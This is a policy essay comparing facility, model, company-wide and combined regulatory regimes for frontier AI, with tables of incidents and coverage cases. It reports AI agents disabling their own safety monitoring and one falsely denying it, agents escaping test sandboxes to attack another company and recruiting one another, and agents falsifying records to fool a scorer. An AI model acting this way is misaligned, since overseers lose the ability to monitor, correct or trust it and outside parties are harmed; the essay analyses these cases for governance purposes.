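According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI described two cases in October in which agents inside the company took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI thought the behavior might be harmless persistence but had no satisfying explanation for it. The cases did little harm, but they are worrying because a company relies on monitoring to find out about other incidents.

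### Networks and staff

The security startup Cathedral announced in October that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. It said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's program for rewarding reports of security flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards (eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...*, 2026). Both companies have a commercial interest in how the incident is described, but they agree that Cathedral gained access.

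The agents did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude, so a rule that protects only weights or the data centers that hold them would not have covered the intrusion. A company-wide security duty would have applied, and might have prevented the intrusion if it also set a standard for business systems.

On October 9 police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. The company saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (2026). The engineer pleaded not guilty. If the accusation is true, the target was executives' conversations, which neither a cluster threshold nor a model threshold protects. The select agent program addresses such risks by vetting staff and continuing to monitor them.

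The table sorts the incidents by what failed and gives the most that each kind of rule could plausibly have done.

| Incident | What failed | Data-center duty | Model threshold | Company-wide duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Test isolation, and the models' conduct | Prevent it, if the rule required sealed networks for hacking tests | Disclose it, if the law counted harmless escapes | Prevent it, by requiring a halt after the June alarm |
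| Medicare portal, June | The model's conduct | Little | Disclose it, if the model was above the line | Disclose it months earlier |
| False police tip, July | The model's conduct | Prevent it, if the test did not need the internet | Perhaps nothing, because the model is small | Disclose it sooner |
| Weakened monitoring, announced in October | The models' conduct | Little | Disclose it | Prevent it, by requiring monitors that agents cannot change |
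| Cathedral's intrusion, announced in October | The company's network | Nothing | Nothing | Prevent it, with a standard for business systems |
| Alleged recording device, October | Staff | Nothing | Nothing | Perhaps deter it, by monitoring staff |

The company-wide duty does best partly because the table assumes it is well designed, and a vague one would have prevented nothing. In June, California law already required OpenAI to publish and follow a safety framework that covered the risk of a model circumventing oversight during internal use, but the framework did not lead the staff on call to stop the test.

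### What companies have to report

California's emergency services office has received reports under the state's AI law since January 2026. At a hearing on August 10, one of its deputy directors told legislators that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The law did not require OpenAI to disclose the attack, but according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company contacted law enforcement and other authorities and told the public the day after making the connection.

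AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law's text, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm: theft of or tampering with weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get past controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It excludes behavior during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

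The state's reading is defensible but not the only one. Agents had practiced falsifying records of their own actions, which looks like deception, but METR found that this was meant to fool an automated scorer and only rarely seemed aimed at people. The exception for evaluations fits less well than it first appears, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. A regulator who wanted the report could probably have argued for it. The October cases, in which agents weakened the monitoring outside any such test, come closer to the definition. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported them, because the law exempts these reports from public records requests.

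Biological rules put the line much earlier, at the point where something gets past a barrier or exposes somebody.

| Rule | What the holder or developer must report | To whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| US select agent rules | Any theft, loss or release, even if harmless | Federal Select Agent Program | Immediately |
| Canadian pathogen license | Any exposure | Public Health Agency of Canada | Without delay |
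| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| California | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York and Illinois, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | State authorities | 72 hours |

In the three states, developers have only 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

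If AI law used the select agent program's definition of a release, OpenAI would have had to report in late May, when its agents first reached the internet. Even under California's 15-day limit, the report would have been due about a month before the break-in. Under New York's 72-hour limit, counted from the alarm on June 27, it would have been due on June 30, eleven days before the break-in.

An early report prevents an accident only if somebody reads it and can act on it. The select agent program can suspend a laboratory's registration, but none of the state laws lets officials stop a test. Illinois's governor signed that state's law on July 6, two days before the AI agents got out again, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Even if the law had been in force, it would probably have produced a document but no change at OpenAI.

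One Illinois provision addresses the failure inside the company. It requires large developers to run an anonymous channel for staff concerns and send summaries to officers and directors every quarter (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The team that noticed the agents in May could have used such a channel to reach people with the authority to stop the tests, though a quarterly summary might have arrived too late.

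California's law also requires a report to the state but not to the victim. Data breach laws don't fill this gap, because they put the duty to report on the hacked company, which may not know it was hacked. In Australia the victim waited about three months to be told.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the law to require developers to monitor advanced models for possible serious incidents during training and testing, and to improve security throughout development (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту*). More monitoring would help, but in June the alarm did go off. A rule on what a company must do after an alarm would address the June failure more directly.

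State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, believes that his earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill would also have required yearly outside audits. An auditor might have questioned the rules for stopping a test, but a yearly audit would probably not have fallen in the two weeks between the alarm and the break-in.

On November 16, California's attorney general sued OpenAI under a much older kind of law, arguing that the company's practices are a public nuisance. The town of Reedley used the same legal idea to clear out the illegal laboratory. The state wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

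The suit relies partly on OpenAI's own publications, including its report that agents had disabled monitoring. The state has a fair claim, since the attack harmed another company. But other developers may conclude that publishing incidents is dangerous, and laboratory workers sometimes keep quiet for the same reason. By late July only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models had escaped containment, and KQED points out that silence from the others does not mean they had no escapes. Compulsory reporting would remove much of the disadvantage of being candid, because competitors would have to report too.

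### Why nobody can calculate a rate

An accident rate needs an agreed event to count and an agreed number to divide by, and AI has neither.

The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident, as 700 (one for each agent that took part), or as several beginning in May. Intent makes the counting harder. KQED describes a researcher who told an early Mythos model to escape from its sandbox and get a message out. The model did so, then went beyond the instruction and found a way to the wider internet. The escape was a successful test, but reaching the wider internet was arguably an incident. METR has documented dozens more cases across the major companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, but adding them to OpenAI's 19 would mix different definitions and might count some events twice.

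The exact number of agents is missing too. METR reports that OpenAI's tests launched tens of thousands. The 700 that joined the attack would be 3.5 percent of 20,000 agents, but less than 1 percent of 80,000. Neither rate would predict the next test, because the agents recruited one another through their messages. Their choices were therefore not independent, and the 700 are closer to one outbreak than to 700 separate infections.

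OpenAI's 19 published cases raise the same difficulty, because OpenAI has not published how many tasks its agents carried out in the period. The rate would be 19 per million if they carried out a million tasks, and about one in five million if they carried out 100 million. OpenAI also searched millions of records after the attack, and people who look harder find more cases, as the reviews of laboratory infections did. The cases are concentrated in May and June, but this does not show that the agents behaved better afterward. OpenAI presumably examined the months before the attack most closely, and later cases may take months to surface, as the police tip did.

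Some percentages in these reports apply only to the group studied. METR found falsified entries in about 7 percent of the agent records it examined, but its analysis covered only agents that had joined the message exchange, so the figure does not apply to OpenAI's agents in general.

Companies can measure rates in controlled experiments. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to break into the systems around it, and found that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. This is useful evidence about a safeguard, but it comes from the company and doesn't show the rate in ordinary use.

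METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers. Companies would also have to publish how much their agents do so that others could calculate an incident rate. Canada's count of pathogen licenses is a crude denominator, but it lets the government see whether incident reports rise faster than the number of laboratories. AI developers already count the tokens their models process because they bill customers for them, so they could produce a comparable figure with little extra work.

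## What would a combined system look like, and whom should it bind?

Most laws on frontier AI start from a model and place duties on its developer. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed starting from the developer instead. Their sample rule covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. At $2 an hour per chip, $1 billion would rent about 57,000 AI chips around the clock for a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American firms at the frontier.

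### The case for binding the company

Some serious risks do not depend on the features of any model. A foreign government might steal an important training method from a company that guarded it badly. The company might unknowingly hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the internal checks that would have caught one.

Other risks come from combining models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models, a capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has it. Each might look acceptable alone, but together they could help someone make a weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that hundreds of small models working in parallel would be safer than one large model. The Hugging Face break-in a year later supports their general point, since the agents pooled what they learned.

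One argument for regulating AI developers as firms compares them with banks. A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does later, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A bank's sound product can turn risky overnight if the bank's procedures fail, so American law often regulates financial firms as firms. A chatbot is like the bank's product, because its safety depends on filters and monitoring that the developer can change at any time. But an open-weight model is more like the drug, since nothing the developer does after release affects the copies people have already downloaded.

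A spending trigger also avoids some awkward definitions. Regulators who set a compute threshold must decide whether to count the computation used to produce artificial training data, or a run that crashed and restarted. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that leaving out repeated and discarded work would let developers hide much of what they do. A law that requires a report on each new model must also define "new", which is hard because developers constantly adjust the models they already run. A law that places the duty on the company could instead require regular reports on all its models.

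Spending also has to be defined, because a company might buy chips in one year and use them for five, or divide its costs among subsidiaries. On subsidiaries, Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already look through such arrangements in banking, labor and bankruptcy law, and that evasion would be conspicuous among so few firms. This is convincing for companies under common ownership, but less so for a developer that buys data or training work from independent suppliers.

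If finding a dangerous ability brings new duties, a developer has a reason not to look for one. Duties triggered by spending apply whatever the tests find.

### Who falls outside an entity-based rule

A small firm could build a dangerous model for far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and write that they lack "any very good answer" for risky systems behind the frontier. If only a few such firms existed, lawmakers could write a separate rule for them. They think strict limits on possession and use might be necessary if dangerous models were widespread, but these limits would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They would rather protect power grids and other infrastructure against attack, partly by using the best models for defense.

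Theft is one argument for regulating companies, because an entity-based rule can require a developer to guard its secrets and vet its staff. But the rule has no effect on the thief, who may be in another country, and it does not bind someone who downloads published weights.

These gaps were easier to accept in July 2025, before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro with most of its hacking skill intact.

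### Licenses, registers and examiners

An entity-based trigger determines who has duties, but those duties could range from publishing safety information to undergoing constant inspection, as nuclear plants do.

Licensing is near the strict end. The select agent program's research license, which Anderson-Samways and Acharya see as a possible model for AI, covers only high-risk work. Drug regulators require tests and can refuse approval based on the results. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a firm with more products on the way has a strong reason to behave well, because it will soon need another approval. AI developers release models every few months, so this incentive should work on them too.

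*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) says an American regulator could require permission at three points: before training, before the release of weights and before remote access. One of its examples is nuclear power, where a company needs a permit to build a reactor and a license to operate it. The paper predicts that such a system would survive a free-speech challenge, because approval procedures give developers ways to contest a decision. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests making access to the newest chips conditional on accepting oversight. That would work only while chips are scarce and their makers cooperate.

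*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a lighter system. Developers of the most advanced models would tell the government, in confidence, how large a model is, what data went into it, how they tested it and what they know about its risks, but they would not have to meet any standard. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers must check that a new employee may work in the country. Foreign developers would then need to register to find customers, and the government could take a model off the market quickly by suspending its registration.

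Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins, leaves open whether a business should have to check an open-weight model that it downloads for its own use. She reasoned that such models were too small to count as frontier models, which may soon change. She would also register AI agents, so that anyone they harmed could find the person or company responsible. With a register, the operators of Australia's Medicare portal might have learned sooner whose agent had got in, if the agent had identified itself.

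In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that federal officials write minimum standards for every covered developer's safety framework. Examiners would supervise each company continuously, as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. Later versions of the standards could not reduce the margin of safety, which would prevent a retreat like Anthropic's in February. Developers would also report every quarter on how much of their own research AI had taken over. The system would lapse after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

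The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, combines the triggers. It starts with a compute threshold and adds duties as a developer's revenue and spending rise.

| Proposal | Who comes under it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Sample spending rule, 2025 | Anyone spending more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI development | Left open |
| Model registration | Developers of models beyond a frontier line that moves over time | Confidential disclosure |
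| Blueprint with federal examiners | Developers of a 10^26 FLOP model that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year | Federal standards, continuous examination |
| FRONTIER Act, lowest tier | Developers of a model above 10^26 FLOP | A public report on each new model, incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | The same, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Published framework, yearly audit, registration |
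| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | The same, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Continuing review by a licensed outside body |

The spending thresholds differ more than they appear to. The bill's threshold of $1 billion over three years averages $333 million a year, so a developer that spent $400 million every year would be "large" under the bill but outside the 2025 sample rule. ARI's $100 million condition currently adds little to its compute condition. Training with 10^26 FLOP costs about $170 million, so a developer that did so in the past year has probably met the spending condition too.

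Both ARI's proposal and the bill would cover only companies with a model trained on more than 10^26 FLOP, so a rich company with only small, efficient models would be exempt. ARI wants the regulator to adjust the threshold and eventually replace it with a test of what models can do. The bill would let a new official in the Commerce Department raise the threshold but not lower it. That would protect ordinary models from rules meant for the frontier, but only Congress could extend the rules to a small, dangerous model.

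The bill's rules on incidents improve on those in the state laws. Developers would have to report any unauthorized access to a covered model's weights and any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. This is close to what the select agent program counts as a release. In return, states could no longer impose their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports.

The Commerce secretary could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and up to 90 days, renewable, on a full one (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). But the secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, and the threshold for harm is about the same as in California's law. OpenAI's hacking tests in June would probably not have qualified. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, wants to add language on containing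 models because of the Hugging Face break-in (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). His addition would bring a laboratory-style measure into a bill whose requirements are triggered by models and companies.

None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, but they had published no text and were still arguing over who should run the safety tests (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relaying a Reuters report).

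### Regulating uses instead

Some critics reject rules on models and developers altogether. Howard (2023), an AI researcher, argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that nobody can guarantee that a model won't be misused, just as nobody can guarantee this for a computer or a pen. He says the only way to make a general-purpose model safe is to keep people from using it directly. A few companies would then have the full model and everyone else a restricted service, which he argues would concentrate power and encourage theft. He would instead punish harmful uses and protect sensitive equipment, such as machines that print DNA.

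The venture capital firm a16z also prefers rules on use. If legislators insist on thresholds, its *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* recommends basing them on revenue so that startups do not bear the costs. The firm invests in startups, but its point is fair, since a compliance team costs nearly the same whatever a company's size.

Rules on use can be more burdensome than their supporters expect. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a 2025 Texas bill that required risk assessments for AI systems affecting decisions such as hiring. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write one, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad. Users also cannot check for flaws that arise in training, such as a tendency to deceive them.

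This year's incidents seem to weaken Howard's claim that a model does nothing until somebody uses it, so developing one cannot be harmful in itself. OpenAI was still testing its models when they attacked Hugging Face. Howard could call the test a use, but then rules on use would apply to the developer's own research, which he wanted to leave free.

Legislators can adopt both kinds of rule. Ball's draft statute sets national rules for developers and leaves the regulation of uses to the states. The House bill divides responsibility similarly.

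### A Canadian design for AI

An AI version of Canada's system would combine a general duty with a short list that brings stricter duties.

The general duty would apply to developers who spend more than a set amount and to operators of computing clusters above a set size. They would register, name a responsible officer, and report any unauthorized access to model weights and any case of an agent getting past a barrier, even if no harm resulted. Operators would also identify their large customers. In Canada, applicants for a pathogen license must assess the risks of research from planning to publication. A developer's assessment would similarly cover training, internal use and release.

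The list would name abilities instead of organisms. It might include substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, breaking into well-defended networks, and conducting AI research with little human supervision. Stricter duties would apply to anyone whose model had a listed ability, however small the company. These duties could include using sealed networks for dangerous tests, vetting staff, protecting model weights more strongly, and getting government permission before publishing the weights.

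A combined system needs both the list and the general duty. A list alone would give developers a reason not to test, so the general duty would require regular tests and let the regulator run its own. An entity-based rule alone would miss a small firm with a dangerous model, which the list would cover. Listing abilities would also address a complaint from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, that models with identical capabilities can face different rules.

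A moving standard suits only the general duty. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the best on broad tests. That definition would keep the general duty on the leading companies without frequent changes in the law. It would be a mistake to use it for the list, because a model that can help make a weapon is no safer after better models overtake it.

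The AI version would differ from Canada's system in an important way, because its general duty would cover far fewer organizations. Canada's duty starts low enough to cover hundreds of ordinary laboratories, while the AI version would cover perhaps 15 developers and the operators of the largest clusters. A threshold low enough to cover everyone who runs a capable model would bring in a very large number of harmless users, as a license for baker's yeast would. But with so few companies under the general duty, the regulator would have to find most listed abilities in small firms' models without those firms' help. It could download and test published models, although by then other people would have copies.

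### Five cases

The table is based on a facility rule for clusters above 10^20 FLOP/s, an artifact rule for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and an entity-based rule for companies that spend more than $1 billion a year. Its combined system is the Canadian design.

| Case | Facility rule | Artifact rule | Entity-based rule | Combined system | Still missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
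| Large developer on its own cluster | Covered once the cluster exists | Covered once training starts | Covered once it plans the spending | Covered from the plan, with stricter duties for a listed ability | Bad decisions by the company's own staff |
| Startup renting 4,000 chips for 60 days | Covers the cloud company if its cluster is large enough | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if its model has a listed ability | An ability that nobody tests for |
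| Open-weight model downloaded to four chips | Not covered | Covers its developer, not the user | Covers its developer if large, not the user | Developer needs permission before publishing a model with a listed ability | Copies already published, and foreign developers |
| Model used only inside a company | Covers the cluster, not what the model does | Covered if above the line | Covered at any size of model, if the company is large | Stricter duties before internal use of a model with a listed ability | Harm between tests |
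| University laboratory training a biology model on 64 chips | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if the model has a listed ability | An ability the laboratory does not recognize |

For a large developer, the rules mostly overlap. Renting a threshold cluster of 100,000 chips for a year would cost about $1.75 billion, so a developer that keeps one busy will normally exceed the spending threshold too. The cluster register is still a useful check because it could expose a developer that understated its computation. California's law already applied to OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in, so coverage is not the difficulty here.

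The startup would spend about $11.5 million. If its chips ran at a third of their 10^15 FLOP/s maximum, it would use 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below even the EU's threshold. The startup could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP about two and a half years earlier if the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If the model that prompted Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 took about 10^26 FLOP, a startup like this one could match it at that rate by the end of 2027, and sooner with distillation. A regulator could prepare by offering small developers short standard tests before release, and could use cloud companies' customer records to help find them.

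Almost nothing binds the person who downloads a model. A possession rule like the one for select agents would technically apply, but enforcing it would mean searching private computers. The useful time to regulate is before publication, when a regulator could still test whether retraining removes the safeguards. An American permission requirement would not bind a developer in China, although Hadfield's check on buyers could keep businesses from using an unregistered model. The remaining defenses against everyone else are the ones Howard favors: criminal law, screening of DNA orders, and repairs to vulnerable software.

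When a company keeps a model for its own use, the main problem is timing. California's quarterly summaries of risks from internal use are too slow for a case like OpenAI's, where the break-in came two weeks after the alarm. ARI would count internal use as deployment, so its standards would apply before any public release. It would also give companies four business days to report a major change in how far AI runs their research. Even four days might be too long for an agent that can do damage in an afternoon, so a company should meet the stricter duties before it uses a model with a listed ability.

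A 30-day run at the university laboratory would use about 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP and cost roughly $92,000. That amount of compute is below the 10^23 FLOP threshold for biological models in President Biden's revoked order. Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition would also exclude the laboratory, because it covers only general-purpose AI. Most laboratories of this kind do harmless work, and requiring them all to register would discourage useful research.

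Funding conditions would suit them better. Universities that take NIH money for genetic engineering already have biosafety committees, which could ask whether a proposed model uses data on dangerous pathogens and what it might help someone do. The members would probably need help from a machine learning specialist. A private company training the same model with its own money might have no such committee. The combined system would cover the company only if its model had a listed ability and someone had tested for that ability.
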